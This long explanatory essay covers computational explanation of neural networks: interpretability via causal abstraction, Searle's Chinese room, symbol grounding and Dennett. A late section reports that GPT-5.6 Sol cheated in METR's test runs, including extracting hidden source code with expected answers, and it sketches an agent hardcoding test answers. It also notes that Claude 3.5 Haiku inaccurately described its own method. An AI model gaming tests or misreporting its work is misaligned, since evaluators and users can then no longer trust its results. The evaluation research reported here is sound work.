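In the three-number sum, a mapping can pass the test even at a layer where the network has done nothing useful with the numbers. The layer's state for (1, 2, 3) differs from its state for any other input, so the mapping can label that state as a partial sum of 3 with 3 still to add. The tester then swaps in the partial sum of 9 from (4, 5, 6). The mapping must turn "9, with 3 still to add" back into a state of the layer, and any state that leads to the output 12 will do. By the third assumption there is such a state, but whoever chooses it has to know that 9 +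 3 is 12. The mapping therefore does the adding, just as the encoding supplied the answer when each program's name began with a digit showing whether the program stops. The fifth assumption covers the runs without a swap, where the mapping changes nothing and the network must get the sum right by itself.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this result with Putnam's claim that a rock implements every automaton. Philosophers had presumed that causal and counterfactual conditions, such as the one Chalmers proposed, would block arguments like Putnam's. Swaps are a causal and counterfactual test, and unrestricted mappings pass it. The proof by Sutter and colleagues covers only swaps that insert values that some input would have produced, which is less than Chalmers asked for. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* argues that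 the problem plausibly affects every causal account of implementation that leaves the mapping unconstrained.

Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments, because a proof that a mapping exists doesn't show that anybody could find it. In one task, a language model completes a sentence that introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then has Kristi give something to somebody. The right completion is Juana. The algorithm they tested records only whether the giver was named first or second, then picks the other person. They looked for this algorithm in language models from the Pythia series, using a small neural network as the mapping.

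They found a perfect fit in untrained Pythia models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. They also found the algorithm in the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task, though the fit was worse. In another experiment, a small network took two pairs of items and had to answer yes if both pairs matched or neither did, and no if only one did. With linear mappings, the fit got much worse in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network held the result of each comparison. When they used non-linear mappings instead, every layer fitted almost perfectly, so the fit no longer seemed to show where those results were held.

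### Many explanations of one small network

Limiting the mapping still leaves more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every part.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and found, on average, about 536 readings per circuit that matched all its activity. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that passed every swap. They found 159, with some for each algorithm.

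One neuron can have several readings for the same reason that Shagrir's three-range device can be either an AND gate or an OR gate. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if the researcher counts 0.4 as a 1, and an AND gate if she counts it as a 0. The choice for one neuron affects the possible readings of later neurons, so the number of readings multiplies across the network. Méloux and colleagues did not count readings that differ only by exchanging 0 and 1, so the ambiguity of the ordinary 5-volt gate would add more.

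The 85 circuits are less troubling than the readings, because a network can contain more than one part that can do the job, just as an aeroplane can have more engines than it needs to stay in the air. But two readings of the same circuit assign different steps to the same neurons, and the tests give no reason to prefer either.

Larger networks made the problem worse. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. No network had just one reading. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the result may not apply to larger ones. They think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale should show why.

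### Which mappings to allow

Requiring mappings to be linear would rule out Sutter's. The largest Pythia model tested began to learn the task with the names at about training step 3,000. A powerful non-linear mapping fitted the model almost perfectly from the start, but the linear mapping's score rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. This suggests that the linear mapping was detecting something the network had learned. However, other researchers have found concepts that networks encode non-linearly, which a linear mapping would miss. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network, so even a linear mapping may compute part of the answer itself. They can't justify a general rule about which mappings to allow, and recommend deciding case by case.

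The mapping must also work on cases it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on sentences with entirely new names, its accuracy was low, apparently because it had memorised facts about particular names. An ordinary test, with new sentences but the same names, had not exposed this. The stricter test checks whether people can fix an interpretation beforehand and apply it without solving the problem again for each case.

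Researchers can also run the same search on a network with random weights. If the search succeeds there too, the trained network's score is no evidence of what the network learned. Yuval Adam used the same reasoning to test the quantum factoring program, which did just as well when he gave it random numbers.

Some papers from 2026 add requirements about where in the network a quantity is represented. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement under interventions shows that the algorithm and the network behave alike, but not which part of the network represents which step. The paper proposes explicitly pairing each concept with its own block of coordinates, so that intervening on the block acts as an intervention on the concept. *Parasite Features* (2026) examines causal abstractions that run through spurious pathways and repeats the common view that requiring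 each concept to correspond to particular neurons is too strict.

A perfect fit can't be the only aim, because a description can fit perfectly and explain very little. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, which is true but not very useful. (The paper uses "interpretation" more broadly than this report does, since a circuit matched with itself doesn't have to stand for anything.) At the other extreme, the algorithm that adds all three numbers in one step fits every layer of GPT-2 but reveals almost nothing about how GPT-2 adds. Researchers want a description that is simpler than the network but still breaks the task into steps.

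Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or change a network's output may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. The researchers compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough for people who want a single one, because it did not narrow the choice to one in their experiments. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence and giving a causal reason for every part of the network that an explanation leaves out.

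Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a more confident view. They hold that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the steps and representations it uses, and that researchers extract this explanation instead of inventing one. They call an account behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activity, layer by layer. The language model's reply about carrying the 1 is behaviourally faithful for this sum, because carrying gives 95, but the trace suggests that it is not explanatorily faithful.

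Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the ideal explanation of a network is unique. This is compatible with the results of Méloux and colleagues, which concern what the usual tests can establish, because there could be one correct explanation that those tests can't identify. The word "match" poses a greater difficulty. Comparing "the sum is near 92" with a list of numbers in a layer requires a mapping from one to the other, and Sutter and colleagues show how much a mapping can hide.

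Ayonrinde and Jaburi also regard a good explanation as a kind of compression, a short account from which people can recover or predict many observations. This may help exclude a mapping that has to contain the answers, because it would be too long to qualify if its length counted as part of the explanation. They conjecture that networks do have short explanations that people can understand. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and say the whole field depends on it.

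The trace of 36 + 59 meets these standards fairly well. The researchers trained the features to reproduce the neurons' output, without reference to any algorithm for addition, and each feature is a weighted sum with a threshold. They settled the labels before intervening, and the label "6 plus 9" led to a correct prediction about a journal's date. So the labels' success can't come from a mapping that had the answers built in. But a different set of features might reproduce the neurons' output equally well and suggest other steps. To find out, researchers could train a second substitute from a different random start, label its features without looking at the first set, and see whether they find the same two paths.

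## Answering questions in Chinese

In the cases so far, people supplied the interpretation. Engineers decided which voltage meant 1, drivers read the lines in a graph as roads, and researchers labelled the features in a language model. Few people think a calculator knows what its numerals stand for. But when a machine answers questions in ordinary language, people often say it understands the questions. If they are right, the machine interprets the symbols too, as its users do.

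Philosophers put this in terms of derived and original meaning. A symbol has derived meaning if it stands for something only because people use it or read it that way. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, gives the example of a washing machine that displays "End", which means something to its owner but nothing to the machine. Original meaning doesn't depend on a reader. Thoughts are the usual example, since someone who thinks that it is raining is thinking about rain whether or not anyone else interprets what goes on in her brain.

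### Searle's room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argues that running a program is never enough to give a machine original meaning. He takes his example from programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but a program with stored information about restaurants can answer that he didn't. Searle attributes to "strong AI" the claim that such a machine literally understands the story. He doesn't object to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

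To test the claim, he imagines doing the computer's job himself.

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing.
2. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify symbols only by shape.
3. They give him a third batch, with more rules that tell him which shapes to hand back.
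4. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the shapes he hands back answers, and the rules the program.
5. In time the rules become so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and they find his answers equally good in both languages. He understands the English questions, but he answers the Chinese ones by comparing shapes. The people outside can describe this work as answering questions about hamburgers, while he can describe only which shape follows which. Searle infers that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand the story either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

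People had already imagined computing without understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Alan Turing described a "paper machine" in 1948, a set of instructions that would let someone produce chess moves without knowing how to play. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing on the results. The next day they learn they had translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

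Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine that does, and he leaves open whether some other material could do the same. He claims that a program contributes only formal steps, whose only power is to produce the next step, whereas a brain has chemical and biological powers that produce thought. Similarly, nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk. He says that any meaning a computer appears to have is in the minds of its programmers and users, so it is derived. This is separate from his later claim, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, that physics alone doesn't fix a machine's syntax.

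### The systems reply

Many of Searle's critics think that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't.

Searle answers by imagining that he memorises the rules and symbols, does every step in his head and works outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, but he still doesn't know which symbol means "hamburger". He concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, since it is just a part of him.

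That last step doesn't follow, because part of a person can do things that the person can't. The philosopher Jack Copeland, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of modules in the brain that solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls. Most people who can catch a ball couldn't solve those equations.

David Cole makes a similar point by changing the questions. If the people outside asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers wouldn't give Searle's height or his breakfast, because his memories and opinions would play no part in producing them. So if anybody understands the questions, it isn't Searle, and his ignorance of Chinese is no evidence about that other mind. Cole also imagines a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in each language express different memories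 and include denials of knowing the other language. He argues that these two apparent minds couldn't both be the mind of the person or machine running the program.

Searle complains that this kind of reply assumes what it has to prove. The only reason to believe in a second mind is that the answers look right, and he denies that this is enough. The complaint is fair, because Copeland and Cole show only that the system might understand Chinese even though Searle doesn't.

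Searle also says the systems reply would make his stomach a thinker, because people could describe digestion as processing information. Haugeland's puzzle with fifteen tokens suggests an answer. People outside the room could already read Chinese, and when they read its new outputs as Chinese, they find sensible answers to new questions. Nobody has a way of reading digestion that does this. A defender of the systems reply can therefore exclude the stomach without excluding the room. But this shows only that the room's symbols can be interpreted systematically, and the people outside may still be the only ones who have that interpretation.

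### Cameras, water pipes and other minds

Some critics agree that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, and propose putting it in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and keeps matching shapes. He adds that critics who make this "robot reply" already concede that thinking takes more than a program, because they rely on causal links to the outside world.

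The concession matters more than the thought experiment, because Searle again looks for understanding in the man, while the critics' claim is about the robot's symbols. If a symbol reaches the man only when a hamburger is in front of the camera, the symbol might stand for hamburgers even though he doesn't know it. Similarly, the voltage from a throttle sensor can stand for the throttle's position although no transistor understands engines. But engineers chose what that voltage would stand for, so its meaning is derived. The critics still have to explain how a robot's symbols could get meaning without such a choice.

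Another reply is that a computer could simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the computer with a man who follows a program to open and close valves in a system of water pipes, where each connection corresponds to a synapse. The system produces Chinese answers, but Searle denies that the man or the pipes understand them. He says the simulation copies the order in which neurons fire but leaves out what their firing can cause.

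This reply is stronger than Searle allows. A scientist could explain in chemical terms why each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain fires, without mentioning Chinese, and nobody would conclude that the speaker doesn't understand Chinese. Searle answers that brains have the required causal powers and programs don't, but he says at the start of the paper that the claim about brains is an assumption. He never identifies the powers, so nobody could use his account to test whether a new kind of machine has them.

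Searle admits that people would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a human being, if they knew nothing else about it. Once they learned that a formal program explained its behaviour, he says, they would regard it as an ingenious dummy. If critics ask how he knows that other people understand anything, he replies that his argument is about what understanding is, not how we detect it. He therefore treats behaviour as good evidence of a mind, but evidence that knowledge of the mechanism can overturn.

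### Grounding symbols in the world

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He compared the room to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that looking up a symbol only ever leads to more symbols. In *Searle's Chinese Room Argument* (2005), Harnad agrees with Searle that thinking can't be just computation.

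Harnad proposes that some symbols get their meaning from an ability to pick out things with the senses, and that other symbols can then be defined in terms of these. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra the first time they saw one. In this way, a few sensory links could support a large vocabulary.

Müller doubts that causal links alone can give symbols their meaning. People's use of the word "gold" has causal connections with the metal, but also with jewellers' shops, chemistry textbooks and fake gold. Something has to pick out the metal as what the word refers to. Müller says that in people this involves wanting to refer to that metal, and a machine that starts with meaningless symbols has no such wants. If its symbols are meaningful from the start, computation didn't give them their meaning.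 He concludes that the computational theory of mind can't explain how symbols become grounded and has to treat some meaning as innate.

### Learning from text alone

Most language models first learned from text, so they resemble somebody with an enormous dictionary and no senses. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that no system can learn meaning from form alone. They define form as the marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between these and what speakers intend to communicate.

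Bender and Koller imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and takes one person's place. It manages small talk, but then the other person reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

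Current language models can give advice about bears, but this doesn't refute the argument, because they have learned from a vast amount of text that includes such advice, whereas the octopus had seen only two people's messages. The example is therefore a poor guide to what language models can do. Bender and Koller's more basic claim is that useful advice could still be meaningless to the system that produces it, and the quality of the advice is irrelevant to that claim.

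Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, shows how much form can reveal by imagining an encyclopaedia in Linear A, a script nobody can read, and a short text in both Linear A and English. The short text is enough to translate the whole encyclopaedia, because the encyclopaedia's author wrote about the same world that English speakers talk about. No short translation could turn a random text as long as the encyclopaedia into facts, because the translation itself would have to contain them.

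Patterns in a text can help a reader choose a translation. Suppose "gavagai" means either "rabbit" or "cooked meal", and "snark" means "fur". If "snark" almost always appears where "gavagai" does, "gavagai" probably means "rabbit". If it almost never does, "gavagai" probably means "cooked meal". Form is therefore evidence about meaning, but the reader in this example already has the ideas of rabbits, meals and fur, and uses the pattern to choose among them. A system with only the text would need some other way to connect the pattern with rabbits.

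Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that a language model can have such a connection without a body. On their account, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of doing so. A heart's function, for example, is to pump blood and not to make a thumping noise, because pumping helped earlier animals survive. The text a language model learns from carries information about the world because people in contact with the world wrote it. Training can provide the selection, especially when people reward true answers and so favour the states that help to produce them.

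This gives a possible answer to Müller's question about gold. A state refers to the metal, and not to jewellers' shops, if it survived training because it tracked the metal. The weak point is that people who rate answers approve of what looks true to them, so some states may have survived because they track the raters' opinions. On Mollo and Millière's account, researchers therefore need to investigate each kind of state separately rather than reach one verdict for all language models. Searle would add that a state could refer to gold in this way without anyone or anything understanding it.

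### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett denies that there is a further fact about original meaning for these accounts to capture. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. A person who takes the physical stance reasons from what it is made of and the laws of physics. One who takes the design stance assumes it will work as designed, as most of us do with an alarm clock. One who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts it will act on those beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that something really has beliefs if people can predict its behaviour reliably and in great detail from the intentional stance.

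Dennett considers a lectern as a possible counterexample. Someone who already knows that the lectern won't move could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that it won't move, but only because the speaker made up the belief and the desire to fit. The intentional stance adds nothing here, just as a mapping that contains the answers adds nothing to an account of what a network computes.

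The intentional stance does add something when applied to people. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement on Earth from physics alone. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict the exact motions of his fingers on the telephone. But they miss a real pattern unless they also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett says observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact.

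Dennett uses a thermostat to show how meaning could grow by degrees. A device that we might describe as believing the room is too cold could also control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little about it concerns rooms or heat. Dennett imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear for complaints, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel. With each addition, fewer other jobs would suit the device, until in practice only one interpretation fits. Dennett thinks that people's beliefs get their meaning in the same way, with far more connections, and that real representation doesn't suddenly begin at any point between thermostat and person.

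Searle had already rejected this sort of view. He says that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this fact is wrong. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a stricter test. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but the statement that the animal wants food does. A simple thermostat would fail this test, because one mechanism accounts for everything it does.

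Dennett's approach works better for language models than for the lectern, since a user can often predict a reply by assuming that the model knows a certain fact and is trying to help. But these predictions sometimes fail. A user who treated Claude 3.5 Haiku as a rational agent would expect it to know how it had just added 36 and 59, yet its reply described a different method from the one it had used. Dennett expects such gaps even in people, and says that in some cases there is no fact about exactly what someone believes. On his view, then, people may be justified in attributing beliefs about geography to a language model, but not in treating its statements about itself as beliefs.

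David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in AI* (2025), wants evidence from a system's mechanism as well as its behaviour. He proposes "thought logging", a record of the propositions an AI system believes, wants or considers likely as it runs. Labelled features don't provide this record, because a feature for Paris and one for rain could both be active whether a system believes that it is raining in Paris, hopes so, or is merely considering the idea. Chalmers therefore asks researchers to find out how a system combines concepts into a proposition and what attitude it takes to that proposition. Even a complete log would need a theory of what makes an internal state be about Paris, and Dennett, Harnad, and Mollo and Millière disagree about that.

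### Smith on reckoning and judgment

Smith's book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is the kind of calculation that computers excel at, and people can interpret its results as being about the world. Judgment is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", a definition quoted in Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026). According to Smith, a system with judgment needs more than symbols that refer to things. It must be able to tell its representations from the things they represent, and it must care whether they match.

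The argument begins with how people divide the world into objects, which Smith calls registration. An article in the London Review of Books describes his example of islands in Georgian Bay, Ontario. On a map, each island has a clear edge. An aerial photograph also shows the land under the water, and it is hard to say where an island ends or even how many there are. Somebody had to work intelligently to produce the map's neat objects, and they suit some purposes better than others. A sailor worried about her keel needs to know about rock just below the surface, which the map may show as sea.

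Early AI programs used only the objects and properties that their programmers gave them. Hauser's review, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence; Cloud Ethics*, mentions a kind of program that might suggest boiling a patient's kidney to cure an infection. Boiling does kill bacteria, so each step could be correct in the program's own terms, but anyone who cared about the patient would see that something had gone wrong. Smith thinks trained networks register the world in much finer detail but are still reckoning.

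For Smith, a machine's success under our interpretation doesn't establish that it has judgment. The machine only produces a pattern of outputs. The people testing it interpret that pattern, find out the facts and care whether the two agree, so in Smith's terms they are the ones who defer to the subject matter. The machine can pass on every input they try even if nothing in it distinguishes a representation from what it represents, and even if a mismatch between them would make no difference to it. A calculator, for example, is always right over a wide range of inputs but has no stake in arithmetic.

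This also separates Smith from those who think that sensors would be enough. Suppose engineers add a camera to a route program, which now marks a road as closed when the camera detects a barrier. The camera gives the program new patterns, which the engineers have decided should replace the old ones. If the wind blows an unused barrier across an open road, the program will mark that road as closed. A driver might notice that there are no workers or holes, get out and move the barrier. To do this, she has to treat "closed" as her own description of the road, which could be wrong, and go by the road itself.

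Mitchell, a computer scientist and a friend of Smith's, compares such situations to a museum in a children's book. The museum's rooms are supposed to contain everything in the world, sorted into categories, but a last door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. She takes the comparison from a 2021 paper about AI benchmarks by Deborah Raji and others.

### Is the ideal of judgment too high?

A program could learn to deal with stray barriers as well, and people could test it on situations its designers hadn't foreseen. Good results would be some evidence that it can notice when its categories don't fit. Smith could still call the improved program a reckoner, because noticing a mismatch doesn't require caring about it. This protects his distinction from counterexamples but also makes it hard to use. He doesn't restrict judgment to human beings, yet he gives engineers no test for whether a machine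 they've built has it.

People often fall short of the ideal too. Hauser points out that racism and sexism existed in people long before anyone found them in algorithms, and asks what this means for Smith's proposal to combine AI systems with human judgment. A person who can exercise judgment isn't necessarily the safer choice, since she may be tired, prejudiced or careless.

A decision about deployment depends more directly on how often errors occur and how much harm they do. Suppose a clinic's doctors miss four of every 100 infections and a program misses two. If all the errors do equal harm, patients are better off with the program, even though it doesn't care about anything. If the program also recommends something as disastrous as boiling a kidney once in 10,000 cases, the doctors may be the better choice. The clinic can make this comparison without deciding whether diagnosis requires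 judgment, and Smith offers no clear rule for deciding which tasks do.

His distinction between reckoning and judgment helps to explain why the rare errors could be so bad. A doctor who cares about the patient has a reason to reject an absurd treatment even if no rule mentions it. A program that only reckons may have no such reason, and a clinic that had looked only at ordinary cases wouldn't know. The distinction is therefore a reason to look for such errors, but people can't use it to work out how often they occur.

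Hauser raises a different problem about deferring to the world. AI systems now help to create parts of the world, such as credit scores. If lenders refuse a woman loans because her score is low, the score becomes a fact about her situation that anybody dealing with her finances has to take into account. Anyone who defers to such facts is partly deferring to an algorithm's output. The Berlin street that emptied because a map showed a traffic jam is a simpler case.

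### What depends on the AI systems of 2019

In the book, Smith predicted that neither deep learning nor any then-current proposal for a third wave of AI would lead to genuine intelligence. He also wrote that no approach to AI had begun to address how to construct judgment, and Mitchell says this "remains true today". She grants that AI systems have since won gold medals in mathematics competitions, written complex code and carried on fluent conversations, but she counts all of this as reckoning. She believes that current language models have no self for which anything is at stake, and she presents this as her own view, not as a test result.

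Some of the older criticism depends on what the systems could do at the time. Smith objected to networks whose detailed internal states are reduced to a single label or score, because this throws away the detail that made them better than earlier programs. The objection applies less well to a language model that can write several paragraphs of qualifications, but it applies again if a company uses the model only to accept or reject job applications. The London Review of Books article, written before today's language models, reported that researchers had struggled to assemble the meaning of longer passages with statistical methods. Language models now summarise whole books, so that difficulty is no longer a reason to think they can't handle long texts.

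Armstrong made a more specific prediction. He suspected that the GPT series, with its ungrounded symbols, would level off near the best human ability, because a system can imitate human writing without modelling the physics behind it. His reason applies to systems trained only to imitate text. Developers now also train language models by rewarding solutions that pass a check, such as a correct proof or a working program, so the training rewards more than imitation. If such a system exceeds human ability in mathematics, his prediction about GPT models may have failed, but the result wouldn't show whether its symbols are grounded.

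Searle said that his argument didn't depend on the details of Schank's programs, and in one sense he was right, because a person could in principle do a language model's arithmetic by hand. But a model with ten billion weights needs roughly ten billion multiplications to produce each token, which is a word or part of one. At one multiplication per second, that would take a person more than 300 years. It's easy to picture a man with a rule book and scratch paper, and picturing him makes it seem obvious that nothing in the room understands. Nobody can picture the larger calculation well enough for a similar impression to be good evidence, though the calculation's size isn't evidence of understanding either.

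Smith's central argument doesn't depend on the system's size or skill, because a correct output can come from either reckoning or judgment. Whether a particular system has anything at stake depends partly on how it works, and the answer could change. In an ordinary language model, the engineers decide during training what counts as an error, and they usually fix the weights before people use it. A wrong answer then causes a problem for the user but doesn't change the weights. If engineers built a system that kept learning from the results of its own actions, and whose continued operation depended on getting things right, mistakes would have consequences for the system itself, though Smith would still ask whether those consequences mattered to it.

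## Scoring an AI system's test results

In June 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published three estimates of how long a software task OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, all based on the same set of runs (METR 2026). The model had cheated in some runs, more often than any public language model METR had tested in the same way. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Nobody could choose between these ways of scoring from a record of the machine's states alone, because whether a run was cheating depends on what the task's instructions mean.

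### One set of runs, three time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time. An agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it use tools for many steps in a row, for example to run commands on a computer.

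METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays specialists to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the agent six times on each task, then fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon, and b determines how sharply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 per cent. With a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1, the agent has an 80 per cent chance on a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on an eight-hour one.

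The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

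METR counts a run as cheating if the agent improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The way a tester scores such runs can greatly change the result. Suppose an agent makes ten runs on 16-hour tasks. It succeeds without cheating in three, fails in three and passes by cheating in four. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a success rate of 30 per cent, discarding them gives 50 per cent, and counting them as successes gives 70 per cent. With b still equal to 1, the horizons are about 7, 16 and 37 hours.

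METR's actual figures are much further apart:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and says none of the three figures is a robust measurement.

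Counting cheating as success measures how often GPT-5.6 Sol can pass by any means. Counting it as failure, which is METR's standard method, measures how often the model completes a task within the rules. This may understate how often the model could do so, because it might have been able to do some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Discarding the runs with cheating would overstate the model's honest ability if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise do.

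On the standard method, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Based on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

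### When only the result matters

Most people who use a computer care about what it achieves. A company that orders a payroll program from an AI agent wants its staff to get the right wages, whether the agent wrote the program from scratch or adapted an old one. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, the harm to patients is the same even if the mechanism was unusual. An uninterpreted description wouldn't help the company or a regulator decide whether the outcome was good, because it doesn't mention wages or patients.

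Rules about mechanisms can also exclude good systems. If a government had required every official weather forecast to come from equations of motion, forecasters could not have used the trained weather models that often do better. Even cheating, in METR's sense, isn't always bad outside a test. A programmer who finds an existing solution to her problem should usually use it, but a tester who wants to know whether she could have solved it herself will tell her not to look.

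Passing a test may not be the result the user wanted. Suppose a customer asks for a program that finds the largest prime factor of any number, and the hidden tests use 35, 91 and 561. An agent that extracts the expected answers can write a program that only returns the stored values 7, 13 and 17. The program passes every test, but it can't return 11 when the customer enters 77.

Two interpreted descriptions apply to this program. It gives the right answer for three particular numbers, and it does not find the largest prime factor of numbers in general. The customer needs to know the second, and she can discover it by trying 77, without reading the program. So someone who cares only about results still has a reason to object to this kind of cheating.

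### Clever Hans

Trying new inputs doesn't always work, as the case of the horse Clever Hans shows. In Berlin in the early 1900s, the retired teacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited Hans, who seemed to answer sums by tapping a hoof. A commission of experts examined Hans in 1904 and found no trick. Hans could answer new sums, even when his owner was away and someone else asked the questions.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who published his results in 1907, instead changed whether the questioners knew the answer. He and von Osten each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the sum, and Hans usually failed. Hans also did badly when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst found that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and made a tiny head movement when the taps reached the number they expected. Hans stopped tapping at that movement, which the questioners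 did not know they were making.

In the public demonstrations, Hans's taps matched the sums over a wide range of inputs, so he passed the same kind of test that we applied to the three-bit adder. But the questioner did the adding. (The testers of the dog that "factored" 15 and 21 likewise supplied the answer, by choosing multiples of three.) Hans could answer a very hard problem if the questioner knew the answer and stood in view, but he couldn't add 2 and 3 if nobody present knew the sum. Anyone who knew the mechanism could predict this, but testing him on more sums would not have revealed it if the questioners knew the answers.

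Pfungst learned all this without looking inside the horse. Studying a mechanism can sometimes be done the same way, by carefully changing the conditions instead of opening up the machine. But there are too many conditions to try them all, so a tester has to choose which to change. Pfungst suspected that the questioners were giving the horse cues, so he kept the answer from them. Researchers who test language models on forecasting have a similar reason to use questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

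Plenty of evidence suggests that an agent's success in one kind of work may not carry over to another. In a January note on the limits of its time-horizon measure, METR (2026) reports that horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the agents perceive images poorly. It gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. These results show that a limit exists, but to predict the next one, an engineer needs some idea of why the agent fails.

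### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with tests of things they can't observe directly, such as personality. They use the term construct validity for how well a test result supports a claim about what the test is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers.

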